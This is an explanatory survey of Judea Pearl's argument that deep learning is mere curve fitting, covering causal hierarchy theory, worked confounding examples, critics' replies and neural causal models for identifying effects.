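# The causal critique of deep learning as curve fitting, and how the two fields came to work together

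## What do association, intervention and counterfactual mean?

The causal critique of deep learning is the argument that neural networks, which learn by finding patterns in data, cannot learn what causes what from those patterns alone. It comes from causal inference, the field that works out the effects of drugs, taxes and other actions, often without an experiment, using records of what people happened to do. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed much of the field's mathematics. From 2017, he and other causal inference researchers argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, only fits curves to data and so cannot reason about what would happen if someone acted differently. Within a few years, some leading deep learning researchers had adopted part of the argument. They worked with causality researchers to set up a programme called causal representation learning,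 which aims to train networks to find causes and effects in raw inputs such as pixels.

Both the critique and the joint work depend on a distinction between three kinds of question. A doctor can ask how patients who took a drug usually fare, how patients will fare if she prescribes it, and how a patient who took it and died would have fared without it. Pearl calls these questions of association, intervention and counterfactual. The first two can have opposite answers, and the third may have no definite answer even when the other two do.

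### Learning to predict from examples

A neural network takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cow. The output depends on the network's parameters, often many millions of numbers, which start out more or less random. To train the network, engineers collect examples with known answers. A program runs the inputs through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. Cho (2024) explains in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* that the network then approximates a conditional probability, P(y | x), which is how likely the answer y is given the input x. Cho adds that quite different processes can produce the same P(y | x), so even a perfect fit doesn't show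 which of them generated the data.

Low error on the training examples is only useful if it carries over to new ones. The standard theory of why it does, summarised in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022), assumes that every example, old or new, is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. If so, and if there are enough training examples for how flexible the network is, training error is a good guide to later error. Developers usually check by holding back some of their data as a test set. But the test set comes from the same source as the training data, so a good score on it is evidence about how the network will perform on similar data and little else.

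### Mechanisms, graphs and the do-operator

P(y | x) describes what tends to go with what. To talk about causes one needs an account of how the values came about, and the usual one is a structural causal model: a set of variables, each computed by a mechanism from its direct causes and unobserved noise. In symbols,

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

where PA_i stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of X_i, U_i for the noise and f_i for the mechanism. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, complete the definition with a probability distribution over the noise, which makes the whole model generate data. The sign := means that the right side determines the left and never the reverse. Cho's illustration is a book on a desk. Its new position depends on how hard someone pushes it and on the friction of the desk, which here plays the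 part of the noise. A harder push moves the book further, but picking the book up and putting it down elsewhere does nothing to the push. A causal graph is a drawing of such a model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and the formulas left out.

The do-operator, written do(X = x), means setting X to x from outside. It replaces the mechanism that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism alone. On the graph, this deletes all arrows into X. The blog post *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018) uses the pressure gauge on an espresso machine as an example. If the needle points to 1 bar, the pressure in the boiler is probably close to 1 bar. But if someone pushes the needle to 1 bar with a finger, the pressure doesn't change. So P(pressure | reading) and P(pressure | do(reading)) differ for the same machine.

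Association, the first of the three levels, concerns what seeing X tells us about Y, written P(y | x). *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) gives the example of what a symptom tells us about a disease. Intervention concerns what happens to Y if we set X, written P(y | do(x)), such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. A counterfactual concerns what Y would have been had X been different, given what did happen. For example, once my headache has gone, I may want to know whether the aspirin stopped it.

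Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges the three levels in a causal hierarchy, also known as the ladder of causation. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can therefore also be used to answer questions about intervention and association. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from a lower level are almost never enough, on their own, to answer questions at a higher level.

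### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same illness, half of them severely (Z = 1) and half mildly (Z = 0). Doctors give a treatment (X = 1) mostly to those who seem to need it, so 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones receive it. Y indicates whether the patient recovers.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 160 of 400 recover (40%) | 20 of 100 recover (20%) |
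| Mild | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 280 of 400 recover (70%) |
| All | 250 of 500 recover (50%) | 300 of 500 recover (60%) |

Within each group, the treatment raises recovery by 20 percentage points. Yet over all patients, the treated recover less often than the untreated, because severity influences both who gets the treatment and who recovers, so most treated patients have poor prospects. A common cause like this is called a confounder. It makes two variables vary together even where neither affects the other.

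The figures of 50% and 60% correctly answer the associational question. An insurer who wants to predict recovery and knows only whether a patient had the treatment should use them, and a network trained on columns X and Y would learn them too. They are misleading only for someone deciding whether to treat a patient.

For that decision, write the example as a structural causal model:

Z := f_Z(U_Z)
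X := f_X(Z, U_X)
Y := f_Y(X, Z, U_Y)

Setting do(X = 1) replaces the middle line with X := 1. Everyone now gets the treatment, and half still have severe cases because the first line has not changed. The recovery rate is therefore 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%. Under do(X = 0), it is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 45%. Treating everyone instead of no one therefore raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, even though the raw comparison showed a rate 10 points lower among the treated.

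The general recipe is the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

This formula averages the recovery rates at each level of severity, weighting each rate by that level's share of the whole population. The formula for seeing, P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), differs only in its weights, which are the shares among those who actually got x. For the treated, these are 80% and 20%, and 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% gives the 50% in the table.

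Everything on the right of the adjustment formula can come from observational data, meaning data recorded without setting any of the variables. The effect is therefore identifiable, which means that the available data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. A randomised trial would give the same 65% and 45%, because assigning treatment by coin toss removes the arrow from severity to treatment.

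But this result depends on the causal assumptions. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) compares two stories that can fit the same table. In the first, Z is a trait such as sex, which patients have before treatment and which affects both treatment and recovery. In the second, Z is blood pressure, which the treatment changes. If the second story applies to the numbers above, Z = 1 means high blood pressure an hour after the treatment. The treatment causes this in many patients, and it makes recovery less likely. If nothing else confounds the comparison, the raw figures of 50% and 60% are now the right ones, and the treatment does harm. The adjustment formula would still give 65% and 45%, showing a gain of 20 points when the treatment actually causes a loss of 10.

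The table is identical in the two stories, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them, since either graph can generate any distribution over the three variables. Whether the adjustment formula is valid depends on the graph. Pearl's condition for using it, the back-door criterion, is that X does not affect Z and that Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. In this example, neither part can be established from the data alone, so we need outside knowledge, such as that doctors assessed severity before prescribing anything. If doctors also based their prescriptions on an unrecorded factor that affects recovery, adjusting for severity will not be enough.

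Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which 74% of those who took a drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone were given the drug and 40% if no one were. In their model, doctors prescribe the drug mainly for a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease, who tend to survive anyway.

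### One treated patient who died

In the first story, where Z is severity, we now assume that patients who do not recover die. A severely ill patient had the treatment and died. Would this patient have lived without the treatment?

This patient's death under treatment is evidence about what sort of case it was, so the counterfactual answer has to take it into account. The 20% recovery rate of untreated severe patients does not, because it answers an interventional question about severe patients in general. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) illustrates the difference with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you call heads and lose. As an intervention, calling heads instead of tails has no effect on your expected winnings, but given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer.

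Schölkopf and von Kügelgen list three steps for answering counterfactual questions with a structural causal model. We work out the noise from what happened (abduction), change the mechanism of the variable in question (action), and recompute the outcome with the noise held fixed (prediction). In their example the mechanism is Y := 3X + U, and we observe X = 2 and Y = 6.5. The noise U must have been 0.5, so Y would have been 3.5 if X had been 1. Without the observation, we could predict only that Y will fall somewhere around 3 under do(X = 1).

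The procedure needs the mechanism itself, and percentages do not supply it. Let U be a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, that sums up everything unrecorded about a severe patient. Here are two mechanisms that fit the example:

- **Mechanism A:** with treatment, the patient recovers if U is below 0.4, and without it if U is below 0.2.
- **Mechanism B:** with treatment, the patient recovers if U is below 0.4, and without it if U is above 0.8.

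Both models give 40% recovery with treatment and 20% without, in the hospital's records and in any randomised trial. In both, this patient, who died after treatment, must have had a U of at least 0.4. Under A, the patient would also have died without treatment. Under B, everyone with U above 0.8 would have lived without treatment, and they make up a third of those who die with it. The probability that the treatment killed this patient is therefore zero under A and one third under B.

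The data cannot show which of A and B is right, because no one ever observes the same person both with and without the treatment. Wang and colleagues note that even randomised experiments cannot recover how a person's two possible outcomes are related. Trial data do give a range for the probability that a patient who died under treatment would have lived without it. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2014) works through the case of Ann, who took a drug and died. In a trial, 30 of 100 people who took the drug died, as did 12 of 100 who did not take it. These rates imply that the probability that Ann would have lived without the drug is at least 60%, which might satisfy a civil court. For the severe patient above, the paper's formula gives a range from zero to one third, with A and B at the two ends. For a mild patient who died under treatment,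 the range is zero to one, so the data do not narrow it at all.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that such probabilities become identifiable if there is no confounding and the treatment never turns a good outcome into a bad one. Under the second condition, the answer for both patients is zero. But a trial that reports an average benefit does not establish that condition, because it concerns individuals.

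Yang and Bareinboim point out in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* that a special form of randomisation can measure some counterfactuals, such as how a diet would affect people who would naturally have followed a different one. But no experiment can measure the joint probability that a person would recover with a treatment and die without it.

### When the data change

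The hospital's raw figures also hold only while its doctors keep choosing patients the same way. If the hospital began assigning the treatment by coin toss, recovery among the treated would rise from 50% to 65%, and a network that had learned the old figure would be wrong, even though the treatment worked exactly as before. This is an example of a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers call performance under such a shift out-of-distribution performance.

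A spurious feature is an input that predicts the answer in training, but through a relation that can change when the system is used. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of a cow on a beach, which a vision system may fail to recognise if the cows in its training photographs rarely stood on sand.

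## What did Judea Pearl and others hold against deep learning?

By 2017, researchers knew that a small change to a picture could make a neural network misread it. That July, Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, cited such failures in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) as one reason to doubt that deep learning had come anywhere near human intelligence. Over the next four years, his colleague Judea Pearl made a stronger version of the case, arguing that systems that learn only by finding patterns in recorded data will never work out the effects of an action, however much data they get.

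### Darwiche on fitting functions

Darwiche compares two ways of getting a computer to find the dog in a photograph. In what he calls the model-based approach, programmers write down knowledge about dogs and the computer reasons with it, using logic or probability. In the function-based approach, they look for a function that turns pixels into the answer "dog" and fit it to examples, much as students fit a curve to measurements in a physics lab. Neural networks are the main tool of this second approach. Darwiche notes that some people call it curve-fitting, a name he thinks understates how rich the fitted functions are.

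In principle a function can capture any behaviour, since anything that senses and acts maps inputs to outputs. The open question was which functions are compact enough to compute quickly and simple enough to learn from the data we have. The functions for recognising objects in some kinds of image, and for some speech and language tasks, turned out to meet both conditions. Darwiche therefore thinks the progress of those years taught us more about the tasks than about neural networks, because it showed that some abilities we associate with thinking can be achieved fairly well without any reasoning.

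Darwiche also thinks researchers had lowered their standards. Early work on machine translation judged systems against perfection, for example by translating a sentence from English into Russian and back. Someone who can't read French and wants the gist of a web page will accept a much worse translation. His argument is partly out of date, since he asked whether deep learning could pass a multiple-choice science test at the level of a competent middle schooler, and language models have long since done so. But he left open how far function-fitting could go.

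One objection to Darwiche was that no animal can play Go, the board game at which AlphaGo had beaten the world champion. Darwiche replied that AlphaGo is more than a fitted function, since it combines neural networks with a search through possible moves and learns by playing against itself. Playing against itself lets a program see what its own moves lead to, which it can't do by studying a record of other people's games. This kind of learning soon came up as an objection to Pearl.

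### From a workshop answer to *The Book of Why*

In December 2017 Pearl spoke at "What If?", a workshop on machine learning and causality that followed NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Someone asked him afterwards whether deep learning wasn't more than "glorified curve-fitting". The questioner argued that curve-fitting maximizes the fit to the data, while deep learning researchers work hard to avoid overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. Pearl (2017), in *NIPS 2017*, answered that this makes no difference, because whatever you do about overfitting, "you are still optimizing some property of the observed data", which keeps you on the lowest level of the causal hierarchy.

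The hospital example shows why he is right about this, since the same table could arise whether the treatment helps or harms. A training method that uses only the table may minimise error, penalise complexity or hold back half the patients as a check, but it gives the same answer in both cases and so must be wrong in at least one. Avoiding overfitting makes the estimates of the figures in the table more accurate, but it doesn't make it any easier to tell whether the treatment helps or harms.

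Pearl's answer covers only training that makes "no reference to the world outside the data". An engineer can make such a reference by building in the fact that doctors assessed severity before prescribing, or can obtain a different kind of data by having the program assign treatments at random.

A month later, Pearl repeated the answer in his paper on theoretical impediments. He likened machine learning to natural selection, which gave eagles and snakes superb eyes over millions of years. Only humans built eyeglasses and telescopes, and they did so in barely a thousand years. Pearl attributed the difference to a mental model of the world that people can alter in their imagination. He also drew a comparison with ancient astronomy, which he took from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The Babylonians predicted astronomical events far better than the Greeks, whose theories included tubes full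 of fire and an Earth riding on the backs of turtles. But a Greek, Eratosthenes, measured the Earth's radius, and Pearl credited the Greek habit of building models. Neither comparison proves much, but both show that he thought deep learning lacked a model of the world.

The phrase "curve fitting" stuck after a May 2018 interview in Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, in which Pearl said that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". He said he was still impressed, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems, but he was asking what would come next, such as a robot scientist that could plan an experiment. The criticism also applied to his own work in the 1980s, when he developed Bayesian networks, which let computers reason from symptoms to probable diseases. He described himself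 as an apostate for having left that kind of work to study causes.

The interview coincided with *The Book of Why*, which Pearl wrote for general readers with the science writer Dana Mackenzie. In The Wall Street Journal that month, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote that no amount of data would let the machine learning programs of the day work out whether roosters cause the sunrise or the sunrise causes the crowing. *The Book of Why* makes a more careful claim on page 32, that deep learning systems will never answer questions about interventions so long as they use only level-one data and have no causal model. This leaves open the possibility that they could with better data or a causal model. Much of the later argument is about whether a network can get either one without someone building the model for it.

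### Four claims in one

Pearl tended to make his points together, but there are four of them, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

In the January paper, Pearl writes that "interventional questions", which ask what would happen if someone took an action, "cannot be answered from purely observational information", however big the data. His example is a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. It may have sales records from a time when the price was that high, but the price was high then for some reason, perhaps a shortage, and customers may behave differently without that reason. Pearl told Quanta Magazine that this limit on observational data is "a mathematical fact, not opinion".

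Whether the limit matters for deep learning depends on whether deep learning uses only such data, as the description claim holds. In the January paper, Pearl wrote that machine learning systems work "almost exclusively" in a statistical mode. In the interview, he said more bluntly that they were "all stuck there on the level of associations". Both statements describe what people were building around 2018, and they could stop being true without any change in the mathematics. Pearl revised his position in 2023 and again in 2026, with language models in mind.

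The description was incomplete even in 2018. In the same paper, Pearl mentions that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that AI planners learn them by carrying out actions. So by Pearl's own account, a network that learns from its own actions has gone beyond level one, at least for the actions it has tried. However, he says no learning machine of the time could answer questions about interventions it had not met before, such as a ban on cigarettes.

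Pearl writes that robustness to change "requires a causal model of the environment", whereas researchers had tried most of their remedies at the level of association. He argues that we can't tell from associations which mechanism has changed. If the hospital starts using coin tosses to decide whom to treat, only that choice changes, so the recovery rates within each severity group still hold and we can use them to correct the overall figure. If the manufacturer alters the drug instead, the old recovery rates for treated patients no longer apply, but the share of severe cases stays the same. A network that has learned only the overall figure of 50% can't separate what has changed from what still holds.

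For such corrections, Pearl recommends the do-calculus, a set of rules for turning expressions that contain do(x) into expressions that don't. But someone still has to know which mechanism changed, and Pearl acknowledges that a machine can't be expected to cope unless the changes are "localized and identified". The paper doesn't prove that every system without a causal model will fail when conditions change. Experiments can test how often such systems fail and whether causal models do better.

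The remedy claim is that causal models must be added explicitly. Learning machines, according to the January paper, "need the guidance of a model of reality". Pearl told Quanta Magazine that people would program such models first, in perhaps ten years, and that machines would later propose and test their own. He introduces this claim with "I postulate", and it doesn't follow from the limit claim, which shows only that something besides observational data is needed. Experiments could provide that. Even a graph doesn't always have to come from a person. Pearl lists causal discovery among his field's achievements. Under some mild assumptions, search programs can sometimes rule out so many graphs that the remaining ones are enough to answer a causal question.

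### The first replies

Ferenc Huszár, Yann LeCun and Andrew Gelman replied early on. None disputed that observational data alone leave causal questions open, so the argument was about the other three claims.

Huszár, a machine learning researcher, wrote *ML beyond Curve Fitting* after reading an interview with Pearl. He disputed the description claim, because he thought the charge of curve fitting was overstated and ignored reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. He added that a learner that controls some of the variables may be able to sidestep causal questions by trying things and seeing how they turn out. Pearl persuaded him on the rest. Huszár had come across the do-calculus every two or three years since university and had always put it aside as difficult or impractical. Now he was embarrassed to have ignored it, and he called the basics almost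 a matter of hygiene for people who work with data.

Huszár accepted a form of the remedy claim that leaves deep learning a large role. Recognising images or translating text needs only P(y | x), which networks already estimate well. Someone choosing a treatment should first draw a causal graph, then use the do-calculus to look for a formula in terms of observable quantities, and then estimate those quantities, perhaps with a deep network. In the hospital example, the formula is the adjustment formula, and the network would estimate the recovery rate for each kind of patient. A table is enough when there is one measurement per patient, but estimating the rates is hard when there are several hundred. Pearl divides the work in the same way. He wrote in his January paper that deep learning excels at the estimation step, although so far it had worked without a causal formula to guide it.

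In 2019, LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook and had shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He said that year on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Yann LeCun*, that Pearl was "right and wrong about this". He said the people who built the classic neural networks hadn't worried much about causes, but many researchers were now working on the problem. He pointed to a paper from the week before, by Léon Bottou, David Lopez-Paz and others, on how to get a network to rely on real causal relationships. LeCun therefore accepted the description claim for older networks but expected newer ones to overcome the limitation.

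He objected more deeply to the remedy claim. He had thought from the beginning that programming an intelligent machine would not work, because every intelligent being we know of became intelligent by learning. He called graphs and logical rules brittle, and said that the main difficulty was getting from data to a graph. He had no objection to models as such, and described planning with a model of the consequences of one's actions as a form of reasoning. But he doubted that people are a reliable source of causal knowledge. Many small children, when asked what causes the wind, say that trees make it by moving their branches. This mistake is also a fair illustration of the limit claim, since wind and moving branches nearly always occur together.

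LeCun didn't say why the builders of neural networks had paid so little attention to causes, but Loftus (2024) offers some reasons in *Position*. Computer scientists like general-purpose algorithms that need few assumptions, and a causal model needs more assumptions than a predictive one, often from someone who knows the subject. Machine learning also advances through competitions on fixed tasks, usually scored on predictive accuracy. Two models with opposite causal arrows can predict equally well, so these competitions don't reward getting the direction right. Loftus suspects that peer review makes this worse, because each extra assumption gives a referee something to attack, but says this is speculation.

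Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, wrote as an outsider to deep learning. In *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, Gelman (2019) strongly agrees with the book on what he calls a division of labour between qualitative questions, such as which way a causal arrow points, and quantitative ones, such as how large an effect is. He writes that "we need both", but admits that statistics textbooks are mostly about the quantitative ones. When textbooks do discuss assumptions, they focus on minor ones, such as the distribution of the errors in a regression, and neglect whether the data measure what they are supposed to. This supports the part of the remedy claim that says a causal answer needs assumptions about how the data relate to reality.

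Gelman didn't think the assumptions had to take Pearl's form. He doubted that the do-operator "makes sense as a general construct", and referred readers to earlier posts for his reasons. He also thought that Pearl often complicates statistical problems by putting them in a causal structure. He accepted that Pearl's approach may be best for many people, but the book's statement that statistics had become "model-blind" annoyed him, since he and most of his colleagues use models all the time.

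He also objected to the book's claims about robustness. Pearl and Mackenzie write that their methods can carry a study's results over to a different population in situations that would once have looked hopeless. Gelman replied that statisticians already had ways of doing this. One is poststratification, which weights each group's estimate by the group's share of the new population. In the hospital example, this is the same arithmetic as the adjustment formula. Pearl's graph adds a test of whether the arithmetic is valid, and it isn't valid in the version where Z is blood pressure after the treatment.

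In the comments under his review, Gelman was also doubtful about causal discovery, at least for the problems he works on. Discovery programs depend on some arrows being absent from the graph, and in his problems, he says, everything is connected to everything else. Pearl's paper acknowledges that when every pair of variables has an arrow between them, the data can neither support nor refute the graph. If Gelman is right about how common such cases are, a network is unlikely to find the causes in observational data, and the graph will have to come from experiments or from people who know the subject.

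### Pearl's case in 2021

Three years after the book, Pearl (2021) challenged a more ambitious claim in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*. He had heard a lecturer say that all knowledge comes from observed data, some of it through our own senses and some through culture or genes. If so, we could build a mind by repeating what our ancestors went through. We could start with a simple network, something like an amoeba, let it interact with its surroundings, mutate and reproduce, and wait for it to evolve the intelligence of an Einstein.

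The limit on what can be learned from observational data doesn't rule this out, because an organism that interacts with its surroundings intervenes on them, and its data are no longer purely observational. Pearl grants that radical empiricism may be a valid model of evolution but calls it "a bad strategy for machine learning research", a weaker charge than the one he made in 2018.

Pearl gives three arguments. The first is that evolution is too slow. When COVID-19 broke out, people could act quickly on sparse and unreliable data only because they already had models of how epidemics spread. A causal model also helps researchers decide which experiments are worth running. His second argument is about how a machine stores what it has learned. A sound wave and its spectrum contain the same information, but only the spectrum shows the frequencies explicitly. Similarly, some ways of storing knowledge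 make it easy to answer questions about interventions, and researchers need to study which ones do. His third argument is that the answers are for people, who think in terms of cause and effect, so a machine has to put its conclusions in those terms however it works internally.

Of the three arguments, only the one from speed concerns how well a machine can learn, and it depends on how much data and computing power are available. The other two are about making the knowledge usable. They give researchers good reason to learn causal modelling, as Pearl wants, but they would hold even if a network had learned its causal knowledge unaided.

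Pearl ends by calling for a hybrid of fitting data and interpreting them, which many deep learning researchers could have accepted by then. An addendum mentions his emails with one of them, Yoshua Bengio, who had taken up causality. They discussed whether causal reasoning is a variant of machine learning, perhaps one more inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others), or whether machine learning supplements causal inference. Pearl held the second view. He wrote that it is hard to find a needle in a haystack, and probably impossible for someone who has never seen a needle, and that most machine learning researchers had never seen a causal model at work.

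## What does the mathematics prove about neural networks?

In 2018, Pearl called the limit on what observational data can show a mathematical fact. Bareinboim and colleagues published a general proof in 2020, and in 2021 a team that included Yoshua Bengio worked out its implications for neural networks. Two pairs of very small models show why the limit exists.

### Two pairs of models

In Model 1, X is the toss of a fair coin and Y copies X. In Model 2, a hidden coin sets both:

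Model 1: X := U, Y := X
Model 2: X := U, Y := U

Anyone who watches either model sees two ones half the time and two zeros the other half. If someone sets X to 1, Y copies it in Model 1, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1. In Model 2, Y still follows the hidden coin, so the probability is 0.5. A few such experiments would tell the models apart, because X and Y would soon differ if Model 2 were true.

Experiments don't help with the second pair. In both of these models X is a fair coin toss and U is another one:

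Model 3: Y := U
Model 4: Y := X xor U

"X xor U" is 1 if X and U differ and 0 otherwise. In both models, all four combinations of X and Y are equally common, and Y is 1 half the time whether experimenters set X to 0 or to 1. Suppose X = 1 means that a patient was treated and Y = 1 means that the patient survived. If a treated patient died, then in Model 3 U was 0, and the patient would also have died without the treatment. In Model 4 U was 1, and the patient would have survived without it. The treatment in Model 4 saves half of all patients and kills the other half, so a trial that compares averages would show no effect.

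### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that nearly all models have rivals of this kind, even though the models above look contrived. They say that a higher level of the causal hierarchy collapses to a lower one, for a given true model, if every model that agrees with the true model on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher one. We could then answer the higher-level questions using any model that fits the lower-level data. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the set of models for which any such collapse occurs has measure zero. Measure generalises length, area and volume, and a set can have measure zero without being empty, just as a line on a page has no area. If we picked a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of picking one of these exceptions would be zero.

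To see why, suppose X is whether a person gets a treatment, Y is whether they live, and we know that Y can't affect X. Each person either gets the treatment or doesn't, would either live or die with it, and would either live or die without it. That makes eight types of person. Their shares add up to one, so seven numbers describe the whole model. Observations determine three of these, and experiments add two more. The remaining two can usually vary without changing what we observe or how any experiment turns out.

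The exceptions are all models in which some types of person don't exist, which can leave only one possible value for each of the last two numbers. Model 1 is one of these exceptions. Once experiments have shown that Y always takes the value we give X, we know that Y would have been 0 if X had been 0, which answers the counterfactual question.

Observational data alone never determine the effects of interventions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out". Bareinboim and colleagues show that every causal model has a rival with the same observational data but different effects under intervention. If some variables in the true model depend on each other, the rival reproduces the data with a hidden common cause. If none do, the rival contains an effect that doesn't show up in the data.

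*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that the theorem still holds when we know the order of the variables in time, so knowing which variable came first isn't enough to exclude the rivals. It also proves a version that doesn't rely on measure. In this version, experiments fully determine standard counterfactual quantities, such as the probability that a treatment was necessary for an outcome, only in a "meager" set of models, meaning a set that is negligible in the topological sense.

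Observational data still narrow the range of possible effects. Of the 1,000 patients in the hospital example, 250 were treated and recovered, and 500 were not treated. If we know nothing about how those 500 would have fared with treatment, the recovery rate under do(X = 1) could be anything from 25% to 75%. By the same reasoning, the rate under do(X = 0) is between 30% and 80%, so the effect of the treatment is between a loss of 55 percentage points and a gain of 45. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, this range always includes zero, so observational data alone can never show whether a treatment helps or harms.

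### Networks that can represent any causal model

A large enough neural network can approximate any function as closely as we like. A structural causal model consists of functions and noise, and Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that a set of networks can represent the true model. They also proved that the networks will not learn it from observational data alone, however much there is.

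A neural causal model is a structural causal model with a neural network in place of each mechanism. The network for a variable takes in the variable's direct causes and some random numbers between 0 and 1. If two networks receive the same random number, their variables behave as if they had a hidden common cause. To work out the effect of do(X = x), we replace the network for X with the constant x and run the rest. Most networks have no such operation. For example, an ordinary image generator trained on observational data can only produce more samples of the same kind, so we can't use it to ask what an intervention would do. The neural causal model therefore gives deep learning a better chance of answering interventional questions than it usually has.

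Theorem 1 of the paper states that for every structural causal model there is a neural one that gives the same answers at all three levels, provided that the variables have a finite number of values and the graph has no loops. The proof shows how to build the neural model. For example, if blood pressure depends on diet and each has two values, the unrecorded factors can only determine which of four rules applies to a person: always high, always low, high only on the diet, or high only off it. A network can divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals whose lengths match the share of people each rule applies to, find the interval that contains the random number, and apply the rule for that interval.

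Corollary 1 states a limit on what neural causal models can learn from observations alone. The causal hierarchy theorem guarantees that another model fits the same observations as the true model but gives different causal effects. By Theorem 1, some neural causal model reproduces this other model exactly, so the training data can't rule it out. Xia and colleagues quote the sentence in *The Book of Why* about systems with only level-one data and no causal model, and their corollary amounts to a proof of it.

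They illustrate the problem with an invented study of 256 equal shares of a population, which we can think of as 256 people. Of the 144 who eat a lot of vegetables, 54 have high blood pressure, against 78 of the other 112. Xia and colleagues write down four neural causal models that all reproduce these figures exactly:

| How the model accounts for the data | High blood pressure if everyone ate the diet |
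|---|---|
| Diet affects blood pressure, with no hidden common cause | 37.5% |
| Blood pressure affects diet | 51.6% |
| A hidden factor affects both, in the way that makes this rate highest | 64.8% |
| A hidden factor affects both, in the way that makes this rate lowest | 21.1% |

Someone who trained the first or last of these would recommend the diet. Someone who trained the second would conclude that it does nothing, and someone who trained the third would conclude that it does harm. None of them gives the correct figure for the invented population, which is 46.9%.

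Using a less flexible class of networks helps with this problem only if the restriction is true of the population. For example, if we don't let any two networks share a random number, every model that fits the data and has diet affecting blood pressure gives 37.5%. That answer is wrong, because the invented population does contain a hidden common cause.

### What a causal graph adds

Xia and colleagues next build a causal graph into the networks. Each network receives only the variables with an arrow into its own variable, and two networks share random numbers only where the graph allows for a hidden common cause. An effect is identifiable if all models that satisfy the graph and fit the data agree on it.

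Sometimes the graph isn't enough to determine the answer. Suppose a doctor tells the researchers that diet affects blood pressure and that an unrecorded factor, such as ethnicity, may affect both. This rules out the second model in the table, but the other three remain, and the answer could still be anything from 21.1% to 64.8%.

The researchers then go back and record each person's sodium intake. According to the new graph, diet affects sodium and sodium affects blood pressure, with no other route from diet to blood pressure. The hidden factor still affects diet and blood pressure, but it has no direct effect on sodium. Now every network that follows the graph and fits the data gives 46.9%. The calculation has three steps:

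1. Nothing confounds diet and sodium, so seeing and doing coincide for them. Among people on the diet, 25% have a high sodium intake, and the figure would be the same if everyone were on it.
2. The hidden factor can confound sodium and blood pressure only through diet, so we can use the adjustment formula with diet as Z. It gives a rate of high blood pressure of 75% if everyone had a high sodium intake and 37.5% if everyone had a low one.
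3. Putting these together, 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 37.5% = 46.9%.

In symbols, with D for diet, S for sodium and B for blood pressure:

P(b | do(d)) = Σ_s P(s | d) Σ_d' P(b | d', s) P(d')

This is the front-door adjustment, and it gives the right answer even though nobody measured the hidden factor. But it relies on the graph being correct. If diet also affected blood pressure through body weight, for example, the formula could give a wrong answer. The data would not reveal the error, because networks with this wiring can fit any pattern in the three variables.

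Earlier work, including Shpitser and Pearl's *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (2008), had given symbolic methods for telling from a graph which effects are identifiable. Xia and colleagues proved that an effect is identifiable among the neural causal models that satisfy a graph exactly when it is identifiable among all the structural causal models that do. So one can search among neural causal models instead of deriving a formula.

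### Two networks trained to disagree

Their algorithm trains two neural causal models on the same data with the same graph. Both have to fit the data, but one makes the effect as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. If both end up with the same effect, every other model that fits must give that effect too, because its value can't fall outside the range set by these two. The effect is then identifiable, and the algorithm returns it. If the two effects differ, the effect isn't identifiable, because both are consistent with the data and the graph. With unlimited data and perfect training, this procedure is always right.

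For the model that makes the effect large, training minimises

−(1/n) Σ_k log P(v_k) − λ log P(y | do(x))

where v_1 to v_n are the training examples. The first term rewards a good fit and the second rewards a large effect. For the other model, 1 − P(y | do(x)) takes the place of P(y | do(x)). The weight λ starts at 1 and falls to 0.001, so the models first move apart and then concentrate on fitting the data. Real training never closes the gap completely, so the researchers accept an effect as identifiable if the gap is reliably below a threshold such as 0.03.

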